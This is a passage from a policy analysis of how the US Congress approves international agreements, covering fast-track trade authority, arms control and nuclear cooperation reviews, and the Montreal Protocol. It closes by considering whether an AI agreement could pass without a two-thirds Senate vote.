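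Members from districts with balanced trade interests were less likely to support fast track when such districts made up a larger share of Congress, a result that bears more directly on the bargaining theory. The model predicts this because a larger share of balanced districts makes their coalition with protectionist districts moderate enough to bargain hard without wrecking the agreement. In the published version of the study, Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2012) conclude that this strategic choice of negotiator is key to understanding the votes.

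But the votes cannot show that the United States would get better terms without fast track. Conconi and colleagues studied how members voted, not what negotiators obtained. The votes are also a selected sample. Presidents rarely ask for a vote they expect to lose, so the data include only one refusal, in 1998. Too few trade agreements have also been negotiated without fast track for a useful comparison.

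Conconi and colleagues identify two conditions under which the advantage would disappear:

- If both countries' legislatures kept the power to amend, each might use it to seek better terms, and both countries could end up worse off than if they had both given it up.
- If other countries offered similar deals, a partner could negotiate with them instead of the United States.

Even without such rivals, the model implies that a foreign government will usually prefer to negotiate under fast track, because it gets worse terms otherwise. Conconi and colleagues suggest that this explains why Chile concluded its trade agreement with the United States only in 2003, after Congress had renewed fast track. This is plausible, but one case is weak evidence, and Jordan signed an agreement in 2000 without waiting for a renewal. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, they warned that tough American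 bargaining might drive partners away. They also criticized the suspension of the timetable for the Colombia agreement, which they saw as breaking rules that partners had relied on for more than thirty years.

The risk of losing partners is greater when an agreement has many parties. A country can get a better bilateral deal by demanding special terms, but when thirty governments are negotiating a shared limit, each legislature that holds out for special terms encourages the others to do the same.

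A small partner may also need protection after it has signed. *Fast-track authority* (Celik, Karabay and McLaren, 2020) describes a "hold-up" problem, in which one side exploits the money the other has already committed. Companies in a smaller economy spend money preparing for access to the American market before Congress votes. They may, for example, improve their products to satisfy American consumers (*Fast-Track Authority*, 2018, an earlier version of the paper). They cannot easily recover that money if the agreement fails, so their government is in a weaker position than it was before the talks. Congress could then use an amendment to demand more. A partner that foresees this may refuse to negotiate at all, so both countries gain if Congress gives up amendments in advance.

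Fast track only partly protects against hold-up. It forbids Congress to amend the bill, but it does not stop Congress from pressing the president to reopen the agreement before submitting it. Colombia, Peru, Panama and South Korea accepted changes after they had finished negotiating. The ban limits members' last-minute demands, and the guaranteed vote limits how long they can delay once the president has submitted the bill, but a partner's companies can remain exposed for years before then.

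### What members lose when they must take the whole package

A legislator who supports most of an agreement but objects to one chapter must either accept the chapter or lose the rest. Representative Lynn Martin described the same position in 1986 when she voted for a tax reform bill that worried her, saying the choice was "not between this bill and a perfect bill" but between the bill and the death of tax reform.

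When legislators cannot amend an agreement, an executive that wants a strict limit can push the text far beyond what they would have written. In the worked example, the pivotal legislator's ideal limit is 30, but she would approve 59 because it is marginally better for her than no agreement. Nearly all the benefit then goes to the people who drafted the text.

Supporters reply that executives rarely know exactly what will pass, so they need to leave a margin. A president who submits a text of 59 and has misjudged a single vote may end up with nothing. Members can also threaten to reject a package they would accept. They have other ways to influence it, such as the negotiating objectives in the fast-track law, mock markups and demands for changes before the vote. These replies are partly right, but each applies best to a majority or to members of the trade committees. A member with a minor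 objection that few colleagues share would usually do better with the right to propose an amendment.

The ban belongs to a larger set of rules that weaken the usual controls on legislation. The Congressional Research Service lists five ordinary practices that expedited procedures override to some degree:

- Committees decide which measures to consider and when.
- The chambers generally consider only measures that a committee has approved.
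- A majority can decide whether a measure reaches the floor at all.
- The majority party's leaders set the floor schedule.
- Each chamber can choose terms of debate and amendment to suit each bill.

The committees' power to ignore a bill is the most important of these losses, because Congress relies on it to pick out the few measures that deserve its time.

In return for giving up amendments, Congress received consultation and advance notice. The 1974 act also raised from five to ten the number of members whom the executive had to accredit as advisers to the American delegation. Whether this was a fair exchange depends on the alternative. Fast track takes away the right to amend that members have on an ordinary bill. But since 2021 presidents have mostly made trade deals that Congress never votes on, and compared with those, a vote without amendments is a gain.

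### Secret texts

Legislators who cannot change a finished agreement have more reason to read the drafts. The Obama administration treated the draft text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership as classified. Members of Congress could read it in a secure room at the Capitol but could not take copies. A member who found a troubling clause could not publish it or send it to an outside lawyer. The public saw the official text in November 2015, about a month after the twelve governments had finished negotiating it.

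Negotiators have serious reasons to keep drafts secret. If a draft is published, the other side can see which positions a government is prepared to abandon. Groups that stand to lose from a concession also learn of it before anyone knows what the country will get in return. Putnam observes that publicity tends to bring in people who are less worried about failing to reach an agreement, which narrows the range of deals that can pass. He gives this as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy.

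The same theory also supports openness. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator gains strength from limits that the other side can see. If Congress publishes a firm requirement, the president can point to it when refusing to go further, which makes the refusal more believable. Secrecy still protects a negotiator's flexibility, so a legislature could reasonably want confidential drafts and published objectives.

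Defenders of the Trans-Pacific Partnership process can add that secrecy did not force anyone to vote on an unread text. The governments signed the agreement three months after its publication, and Congress could have debated it for most of another year. Legislators had time to read it, but critics can still object that they read it too late, because by November 2015 any change required the consent of eleven other governments. A member who noticed a flaw at that stage could have proposed an amendment under ordinary rules, but under fast track could only vote no or persuade the president to reopen the talks.

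Secrecy during negotiations and a ban on amendments afterward worsen each other's effects, but neither requires the other. The European Parliament's recommendations during talks and the review period in Congress's 2023 law on trade with Taiwan both give legislators a chance to catch mistakes while they are still easy to correct, and the negotiating partner can still rely on the final text.

### Who advises the negotiators

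Some private advisers, like legislators, see drafts before the public does. The 1974 act set up private-sector committees to advise American trade negotiators, and committee members with security clearance can review confidential proposals. Businesses and their trade associations hold most of the seats, while labor unions and other groups have far fewer. Critics argue that companies therefore help shape an agreement that elected legislators cannot amend.

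Putnam describes the committees as part of the bargain that secured the up-or-down vote. They kept interest groups in touch with the negotiators and exposed the groups directly to the consequences of their own demands. A steel producer that hears how a higher tariff would hurt American exporters may settle for less. In Putnam's account, the groups persuade themselves, so the negotiator does not have to confront them.

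Companies would lobby Congress even if the advisory committees did not exist. Putnam notes that people with a large, concentrated stake in an agreement tend to have special influence over whether it passes. Allowing amendments would not remove that advantage, and the contest that Celik and colleagues describe suggests that it could increase it. Advisory committees at least collect companies' demands in one place, where negotiators can compare them.

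But a system that wins over the groups most able to block an agreement may not represent everyone the agreement affects. A patient who pays slightly more for medicine because of a patent clause has little reason to follow trade negotiations and no seat on a committee. If companies obtain that clause during the talks, the ban on amendments prevents members from removing it on the floor. This is the strongest part of the criticism, because fast track is usually defended as a way to keep favors out of an agreement after signature, yet the same rule also protects favors that negotiators granted earlier.

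Without allowing amendments, Congress could reduce the imbalance by reserving more seats for unions, consumer groups and independent experts, or by requiring negotiators to publish summaries of the advice they receive. These changes would make negotiations somewhat slower and less confidential, but they would not weaken the promise to other governments, because they would affect only how the United States decides its position.

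### Who can call off the vote

Under fast track, Congress promises not to amend an agreement if the president meets certain terms, so it needs a way to withdraw that promise when a president breaks them. Critics complain that the trade committees control the main remedy, the procedural disapproval resolution, and that members of those committees usually have the closest relations with trade negotiators. Other members of Congress may believe that the president ignored them but have no way to force a vote on the matter.

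However, making fast track easy to withdraw would undermine the promise not to amend. If any member could force a vote on withdrawal, opponents could threaten one unless the president changed a clause they disliked. They could then amend agreements indirectly, and negotiating partners would trust the promise less. Committees that handle many agreements over many years have more to lose from a reputation for breaking promises than a member who opposes a single deal.

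This defense is stronger in the House, where a majority can bypass the committees with a special rule, than in the Senate. If a president fails to consult senators outside the Finance Committee, those senators must either persuade the committee to act or vote against the whole agreement.

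## How did legislatures handle earlier agreements on dangerous technologies?

Agreements on dangerous technologies often require legislators to accept that foreign inspectors may enter private plants and government sites, and that governments may tighten technical limits after the vote. Trade agreements rarely require either. Congress has never had a general fast track for agreements on dangerous technologies, and has handled them under several procedures with very different delays.

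| Agreement | Concluded | Action in Congress | In force for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | Senate consent April 1997 (74–26); implementing law October 1998 | April 1997 |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections | June 1998 | Senate consent March 2004; implementing law December 2006 | January 2009 |
| Nuclear cooperation with India | July 2007 | Approval by ordinary law, October 2008 | December 2008 |
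| Nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia | July 2026 | Review ends December 14, 2026 | Not yet |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | October 2016 | Implementing law December 2020; Senate consent September 2022 (69–27) | January 2023 |

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its parties must declare the chemical plants that could contribute to a weapons program and accept routine inspections of them. They must also accept a "challenge inspection" of any site on their territory if another party suspects a violation. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections. According to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001), a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

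The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Senate leaders scheduled a vote for September 1996, but the administration asked them to call it off because it expected to lose. Sixty-five countries had ratified by the end of October 1996, so the convention would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States. That deadline forced the Senate to decide, and it consented on April 24. Clinton ratified the convention the next day.

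The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so senators put their objections into conditions on their consent. Supporters and opponents agreed on 28, and the Senate voted down five more that would have kept Clinton from ratifying. One of the five would have made him wait for Russia, which did not ratify until November 1997. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Clinton, 1997), Clinton promised to carry out the 28 conditions and wrote that they covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern."

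According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, some of the conditions protected the Senate's powers. One expressed the Senate's view that future treaties should not prohibit reservations. Another declared that the Senate would consider militarily significant arms limits only as Article II treaties, to discourage presidents from seeking approval from both houses instead, as happened with the 1972 strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union. Two others, on inspections, required Clinton to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis, and that the government would obtain a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that a site's owner refused.

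Congress also had to pass a law requiring private companies to report their chemicals and admit inspectors. Members could amend this bill freely. Both houses passed the provisions in 1997, but the House attached a rider just before a recess and the Senate did not vote on it, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). In 1998 Congress sent Clinton a bill that combined the provisions with sanctions on foreign suppliers of Iran's missile program, and he vetoed it because of the sanctions. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* passed that October as part of a large spending law, 18 months after the convention took effect.

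Tucker identifies three exemptions in the act that damaged the convention:

- The president may refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States."
- Inspectors may not send samples out of the country.
- Narrower reporting rules sharply reduce the number of American plants that must file declarations and accept routine inspections.

The convention leaves more room for some of the act's other limits. The act can require warrants because the convention lets a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches. The act's cap of 20 routine inspections a year, which applies to less sensitive plants when the government needs a warrant, matches a cap in the convention. The act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team. It bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from doing so, presumably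 because Congress did not want a weapons inspection to expose companies to fines for unrelated violations.

The power to refuse inspections has no such basis. Amy Smithson's *Stay the Course* says it directly contradicts the promise to accept challenge inspections anywhere on American territory. A domestic law cannot release a country from a treaty, so the United States still owes the other parties that promise, but the act gives a president legal authority at home to break it. The ban on reservations kept exemptions out of the treaty, but Congress put them in the implementing law, where the other parties had no formal chance to object.

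Claims about the effect on verification are partly predictions. Smithson warned that other countries would exploit the American loopholes, and by 2001, according to Tucker, India and Russia had taken steps to copy them. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) likewise noted that the restrictions might give other countries an excuse. However, no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first four years, so no president had to refuse one. Tucker suggests that the United States did not request an inspection in Iran because it did not want to reveal intelligence or feared a retaliatory request.

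The United States declared its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention in May 2000, three years late, partly because the implementing law was hard to pass and partly because agencies quarreled over which would take the lead. In the meantime, inspectors could not make routine visits to American chemical companies, so most of the inspections fell on European plants. In 1999 European governments refused further inspections until the United States complied. Many other countries also filed late, including Iran, which could cite the American example.

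A fast-track procedure might have prevented the delay by barring the House's rider and setting a date for the vote. It probably would not have prevented the exemptions. According to Tucker, the Clinton administration accepted them as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification, and under fast track it could have written the same terms into its own bill. But the administration would have needed fewer votes, so it might have conceded less.

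### Nuclear inspections

Negotiators of the Additional Protocol dealt with the same worry by putting an exemption in the agreement itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. In the early 1990s, secret programs in Iraq and North Korea showed that its standard inspections could miss a country determined to cheat. The IAEA then drew up a model Additional Protocol, which countries adopt by separate agreement. It allows short-notice inspections, environmental sampling and access to places that support a nuclear program but hold no nuclear material.

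As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept IAEA inspections, but it volunteered to encourage other countries to accept them. The State Department's article-by-article analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, explains that the agreement the United States signed on June 12, 1998, lets the government keep inspectors away from activities of "direct national security significance." The IAEA had already accepted the government's right to use this exclusion.

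Approval nevertheless took more than ten years. President George W. Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in May 2002, almost four years after signature. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) recommended consent with two conditions and eight understandings, and the Senate agreed on March 31, 2004. The Senate's resolution required the president to certify, before ratifying, that regulations on using the exclusion would be in force within 180 days. He also had to certify that procedures for "managed access," which restrict what inspectors can see during a visit, would protect sensitive information.

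The US Additional Protocol still needed an implementing law. In 2004, the Arms Control Association thought Congress might need several months to pass one, but Congress didn't do so until December 2006. Bush completed ratification two years later. The protocol took effect on January 6, 2009, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*.

The Senate had the text for less than two of those ten and a half years, so a deadline for its vote would have saved little time. It also would not have sped up the agencies' work on regulations afterward. Combining approval and implementation in one bill, as Section 151 does for trade agreements, could have removed most of the 32-month gap between the Senate's consent and the implementing law.

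The exclusion made the protocol easier to accept. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, so inspectors there were not looking for a secret weapons program, and it mattered little whether they saw everything. But an equally broad exclusion would defeat the purpose of inspections under an agreement where the riskiest work happens in the places a government most wants to protect.

### Nuclear cooperation agreements

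Congress has come closest to a fast track for technology agreements in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. American companies may export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with the United States. Just Security classes these as congressional-executive agreements, which do not need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

The president sends Congress the agreement with an assessment of whether it meets nine nonproliferation criteria. Committees then consult the administration for 30 days, and both houses have another 60 days to act. The review usually lasts more than 90 calendar days because only days of "continuous session" count, and longer recesses do not.

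An agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. If the president exempts an agreement from any of them, it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Congress cannot change the text under either procedure.

An agreement that is subject to congressional review is hard to block. Congress used to write laws that let it overturn executive actions without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that these legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, and Congress converted several of them into joint resolutions, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law*. The president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of an agreement need two-thirds of both houses to be sure of blocking it. A 123 agreement can therefore survive with the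 support of only 34 senators, the same number that can defeat an Article II treaty. The European Parliament needed only a single majority vote to reject the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement.

The US nuclear cooperation agreement with India needed a vote of approval in Congress, because India had nuclear weapons and would not open all its nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors. After President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced their plan in July 2005, the administration asked Congress to let the agreement take effect automatically after a review. Congress refused. The Hyde Act of December 2006 allowed an exemption from the inspection requirement but required a vote on the finished agreement. It also set preconditions, including progress on IAEA inspections of India's civilian sites and the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting governments coordinate their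 rules.

The United States and India settled the text of their civil nuclear agreement in July 2007. Indian opponents delayed it, and Singh's government had to survive a confidence vote over the deal in July 2008. Bush submitted the agreement to Congress that September, too late for the full review before members left to campaign, so Congress waived the waiting period and approved it by ordinary law. The House passed the bill by 298 to 117 on September 27, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on October 1.

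Members could have amended the 2008 bill approving the U.S.-India nuclear agreement. The Senate rejected a proposal by Senators Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman that would have toughened the consequences of another Indian nuclear test. The final law barred U.S. regulators from licensing exports until India's inspection agreement was in force and India had listed the sites it covered. Congress approved the agreement three weeks after receiving it, without a ban on amendments, but it had already spent much of 2006 debating the terms, and the leaders of both parties wanted the agreement.

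Saudi Arabia's agreement is now a test of the automatic procedure. In a 2019 defense law, Congress tried to make the Additional Protocol a condition of new 123 agreements. But the president could waive the condition by sending Congress a report at least 90 days before the formal assessment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). The Trump administration sent that report in November 2025. It announced the finished agreement on July 22, 2026, and sent the text to Congress on August 24, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

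Under the 30-year U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement, American companies would build reactors in Saudi Arabia. The agreement leaves open whether the kingdom may later enrich uranium, a process that can also produce material for weapons. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study. A separate inspection arrangement between the two governments replaces the Additional Protocol and covers only installations under the agreement, so later Saudi facilities could fall outside it. The documents sent to Congress include two confidential letters, and Republican Senators Todd Young and Rand Paul have objected to the secrecy.

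Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution in October to disapprove the Saudi civilian nuclear agreement. It needs only a simple majority in the Senate because the Atomic Energy Act limits debate, and aides expected a close vote, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. By December 3, the Senate vote had been postponed to the following week, and the House did not expect to vote before the December 14 deadline, according to Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he’ll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Unless the administration reconsiders, the agreement can take effect after that date even if most senators vote against it.

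Members of Congress had less influence over this agreement than over India's because it would be approved if they did nothing. Senator James Risch, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that a ban on enrichment, along with the strictest inspections, "has to be included." A year later he was urging doubtful Republicans to support an agreement without either. If the agreement had needed a majority in both houses, the administration would have had more reason to meet his original demand.

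The administration can in effect add conditions to the agreement, which Congress cannot do under the review procedure. Trump says that Saudi Arabia must first normalize relations with Israel, although the text does not require this. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told CNN (2026) that nothing obliges the administration to finalize the agreement once the review ends. It could therefore wait until Saudi Arabia complied. Merkley and Markey plan to seek restrictions after Democrats take control in January, but Trump could veto those too.

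The agreement may also affect countries whose terms Congress reviewed years ago. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 123 agreement, but that agreement lets it reopen the terms if another country in the region gets better ones.

### A disapproval vote that never reached the president

In 2015 Congress used a similar design for an agreement that the executive did not consider a treaty. President Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief, and he planned to conclude a non-binding deal without a vote. Members of both parties objected. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed the Senate by 98 to 1 and the House by 400 to 25, required him to submit any agreement to Congress and barred him from lifting statutory sanctions during the review. The review normally lasted 30 days, but 60 if the agreement arrived between July 10 and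 September 7, 2015. Obama sent the deal on July 19, so Congress had 60 days.

Most members of Congress opposed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. On September 10, a motion to end Senate debate on a resolution of disapproval failed 58 to 42, two votes short of the 60 it needed. Two more attempts failed within a week. The House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 to 162 but never voted on disapproval. The review period ended on September 17, and Obama did not have to use his veto.

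Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 did not limit Senate debate on a disapproval resolution, so 42 senators were able to protect the Iran nuclear deal with a filibuster. Even without the filibuster, the resolution's supporters would have needed 67 senators to override a veto by President Obama. The deal survived, but no law had approved it, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018.

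The act remains in force. When the United States and Iran signed their memorandum in June 2026, senators from both parties called for a review, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The law that could help Congress kill Trump's Iran deal*. Vice President JD Vance said that only parts of the deal needed approval and that the administration could lift some sanctions temporarily without Congress. Observers also doubted that members wanted a vote, because many Republicans did not want to oppose Trump openly and many Democrats did not want to oppose a peace deal. The act lets an agreement proceed without a vote, which suits members who want to criticize it without deciding its fate.

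### Limits that change after the vote

By the time the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, scientists already thought its limits were too weak. Its parties had agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved the date up to 1996, both without a vote on the new dates in the US Senate.

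The protocol lets the parties "adjust" the cuts for chemicals it already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

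The Senate consented to the Montreal Protocol in 1988 by 83 to 0. The protocol included a procedure for tightening limits on a known list of chemicals, but legislators kept a vote on any addition to the list. Two years later, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency, through the Clean Air Act, to speed up its own phase-out schedule if the parties to the protocol speed up theirs.

The parties also make other decisions, whose legal status was less clear. Developed countries were due to end most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but the parties could allow more for uses they agreed were "critical." They set criteria for these exemptions and approved specific amounts for the United States. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that the agency's rule allowed American users more methyl bromide than those decisions permitted.

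In August 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group. It held that the parties' later decisions were international political commitments that American courts could not enforce as law. The judges thought that treating them as binding law would raise serious constitutional questions, because it would have let an international body make American rules without Congress or the Senate. The ruling did not strike down adjustments, which the protocol expressly makes binding and the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to follow. Negotiators who want future limits to bind in American courts would be safest writing the method of changing them into the agreement and having Congress direct an agency to apply the results.

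The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar short route for changing its lists of chemicals. In November 2019 the parties added the Novichok family of nerve agents, which attackers had used in the English city of Salisbury the year before. The change took effect in June 2020 without new ratifications. Congress still had a role, because one of the Senate's 28 conditions for approving the convention requires the president to notify Congress of any proposed addition, report on its costs to American industry and consult members on whether to object.

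The Kigali Amendment had to go through the slower process because it brought new chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), under the Montreal Protocol. HFCs replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do little harm to the ozone layer but trap heat in the atmosphere. Governments agreed in October 2016 to cut them by more than 80 percent over about three decades. The first Trump administration never sent the amendment to the Senate, and President Biden sent it only in November 2021.

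Congress had already passed the domestic law when the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment in September 2022. In December 2020, with support from manufacturers that had invested in replacements, Congress ordered the EPA to cut HFCs by 85 percent over 15 years. Senators were therefore approving limits that American companies already had to meet, and ratification, unlike that of the Additional Protocol, did not have to wait for a new statute. The amendment received 69 votes, five more than the two-thirds required of the 96 senators present.

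The protocol classes China as a developing country, which gives it more time to make its cuts. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration that China is not a developing country and to direct the secretary of state to propose changing its status. The declaration did not change the amendment's text or China's schedule, because only the parties to the protocol can do that.

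## Could the United States join an AI agreement without a two-thirds Senate vote?

The Kigali Amendment passed the Senate with five votes more than the two-thirds it needed, and American manufacturers supported it. An AI agreement that limited what American companies could build might get fewer votes. Congress could very probably approve limits on commercial AI training or chip sales through an ordinary law passed by both houses instead, as it does with trade agreements. Senators would have stronger grounds to object to this route if the agreement also restricted the armed forces.

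Without a fast-track law, approving an agreement by ordinary legislation instead of as a treaty helps only if 60 to 66 senators in a full Senate support it, which is enough to end a filibuster but too few to approve a treaty. Ordinary legislation also requires a House vote, but an AI agreement would probably face one anyway, since Congress would have to pass a law to punish companies that broke the agreement's limits.

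### Can a law do whatever a treaty does?

The Constitution expressly gives the national government only one way to make international agreements, a two-thirds Senate vote under Article II. For about a century, nearly all important agreements went to the Senate.

In 1995 the law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that Americans had changed the two-thirds rule in the 1940s without amending the Constitution. The Senate had rejected the peace treaty after the First World War, which kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and by 1945 many people believed this had helped cause the Second World War. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman sent several agreements on the postwar order to both houses, while supporters in the House proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish the two-thirds rule. A majority of senators approved the agreements without insisting on two-thirds. In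 1954 Congress approved an agreement on building the St. Lawrence Seaway that the Senate had earlier rejected as a treaty.

Under the view known as interchangeability, a law passed by both houses can do anything a treaty can, though the president still cannot act without Congress. Its defenders add that the House represents the public more directly than the Senate, and that 34 senators from small states, representing a small share of the population, can block a treaty.

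Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, replied that the Constitution's requirement of a two-thirds Senate vote for treaties is a protection for Americans, and that Congress cannot remove it just because another procedure is easier. He accepted that some lesser agreements are not treaties, and proposed distinguishing them by how much they affect the sovereignty of the nation or the states. He admitted the line was hard to draw but did not think this justified abandoning it.

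Neither position fits the record well. If the Constitution required two-thirds of the Senate for every significant agreement, Congress would have approved decades of trade agreements unlawfully. Ackerman and Golove's argument works only if political practice can amend the Constitution. Their history is also incomplete, because the Senate approved the United Nations Charter and the NATO treaty as Article II treaties in the same decade. In 2001 the scholars John Yoo and Peter Spiro separately took the middle position that Congress could approve trade agreements but major agreements on other subjects needed two-thirds of the Senate.

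In 1987, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, endorsed the view that Congress could replace the treaty procedure "in every instance." Its *Restatement* of foreign relations law called this "the prevailing view." But the institute's new draft, published on The ALI Adviser, calls the extent to which agreements must go to the Senate "unclear and contested."

### The court that would not decide

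The main court case concerned NAFTA, which passed the Senate with less than two-thirds of the vote. Labor unions and a nonprofit that promotes American-made goods sued, arguing that NAFTA was void because it lacked a two-thirds vote. A federal district court in Alabama ruled against them, holding that the treaty procedure was not the only way to approve a commercial agreement, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce.

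The appeals court threw out that ruling as well as the lawsuit. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001), the judges held that whether NAFTA was a "treaty" was a political question, meaning one that courts leave to Congress and the president. They gave several reasons:

- The Constitution assigns foreign affairs and commerce to the other two branches.
- The plaintiffs wanted the treaty procedure for "major and significant" agreements but offered no workable way to identify them.
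- A ruling against NAFTA could have undermined every major commercial agreement of the previous half-century.
- No senator had claimed that only the Senate could approve NAFTA.

The judges also found Tribe's sovereignty test unhelpful, since even a simple tariff deal restricts what a country may do. The Supreme Court declined to review the case.

The Eleventh Circuit's NAFTA decision gives limited support for approving an AI agreement without a two-thirds Senate vote. It covers "international commercial agreements such as NAFTA," and the judges accepted that some other agreements may well require the Senate's consent as treaties. An AI company that challenged the agreement could argue that an agreement limiting AI to prevent a catastrophe is a security pact with commercial effects. It could also point to senators who had objected to the procedure, which the NAFTA plaintiffs could not do.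 But a court would still have to decide which agreements are important enough to be treaties, and the Eleventh Circuit thought judges had no good way to do that.

### Commerce or armaments

Congress can most confidently approve an AI agreement by majority vote in both houses when it could pass the same rule without any agreement. Companies spend heavily to train frontier models, sell access to them, and buy chips that cross several borders. Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce very probably covers these activities. The Supreme Court struck down laws on guns near schools in 1995 and violence against women in 2000, partly because they did not regulate economic activity, but a limit on AI training looks very different from those laws. A treaty approved by the Senate could reach further, because the Court held in 1920 that a treaty can support legislation on subjects Congress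 might otherwise be unable to regulate, though an AI agreement would rarely need that extra reach.

Military AI is more complicated. A section of the 1961 law that created the federal arms control agency, 22 U.S.C. § 2573, bars the executive from relying on that law "or any other Act" to commit the country to militarily significant cuts in its forces or "armaments," or to limits on them. The exceptions are when the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorizes the action by "further affirmative legislation." Until 1994 the section covered any such limit, however minor.

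The section does not define armaments. A cap that applied only to private companies would probably fall outside the section, even though the armed forces buy those companies' models. A cap that also bound the Defense Department's own laboratories could fall within it if the models were significant to military operations. Exempting defense research would avoid this domestic legal problem, but other governments might refuse to accept the exemption.

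In any of these cases, a law approving the agreement would satisfy section 2573. The section mainly restricts a president who claims that an older statute already allows the United States to promise such limits. It may not restrict a president who claims constitutional authority alone as much, since it refers to actions taken under an act of Congress.

The Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which advises the executive branch on the law, relied on section 2573 in an opinion on arms control treaties. It concluded that Congress can authorize the president to make an executive agreement that substantially changes an existing treaty, if the other parties agree. In its view, the president has the most authority when Congress has authorized the action. It added that the Senate had accepted something similar in 1988. When the Senate consented to a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, it barred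 the president from adopting a new interpretation of the treaty without either fresh Senate consent or a statute.

This opinion comes from executive branch lawyers, whose own branch gains from it, but it would be useful for an AI agreement. If the United States joined the agreement as a treaty and the parties later wanted to lower the cap, both houses of Congress could approve the change by passing a law. The president would not need a second two-thirds vote in the Senate.

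The Senate, however, has repeatedly declared, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, that it expects to consider significant arms limits as treaties. These declarations do not bind a later Congress, but a president who ignored them could lose the votes of senators who support the agreement and object only to the procedure. Since the late 1970s, presidents have sent the major binding arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties, even when they lacked the votes. After the Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999, President Clinton did not resubmit it as an ordinary bill.

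### The arms agreement that both houses approved

On May 26, 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defenses. The Interim Agreement, which was due to last five years, limited the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea, and the number of modern missile submarines.

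The two agreements went to Congress by different routes. In a letter to Nixon that June, the State Department (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution, which passes in the same way as a bill and has the same force. The department reasoned that the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would apply only until negotiators completed a fuller treaty. The Interim Agreement could not take effect unless the ABM Treaty did. Until the two agreements took effect, each side would avoid doing anything that either text prohibited, unless it announced that it was not going ahead with them.

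The House passed the resolution on August 18 by 330 to 7, but the Senate took longer because of Henry "Scoop" Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who distrusted the agreements. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, which had more bombers. Jackson offered an amendment that "urges and requests" the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to" Soviet levels. The amendment changed neither the agreement nor when the agreement could take effect. The administration supported the amendment, according to a Baltimore Sun article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

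On September 14 the Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 to 35 and then passed the resolution by 88 to 2, according to Voteview's roll calls. The House accepted the Senate's version on September 25 by 308 to 4. Nixon signed the resolution on September 30, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) took effect on October 3, about four months after it was signed.

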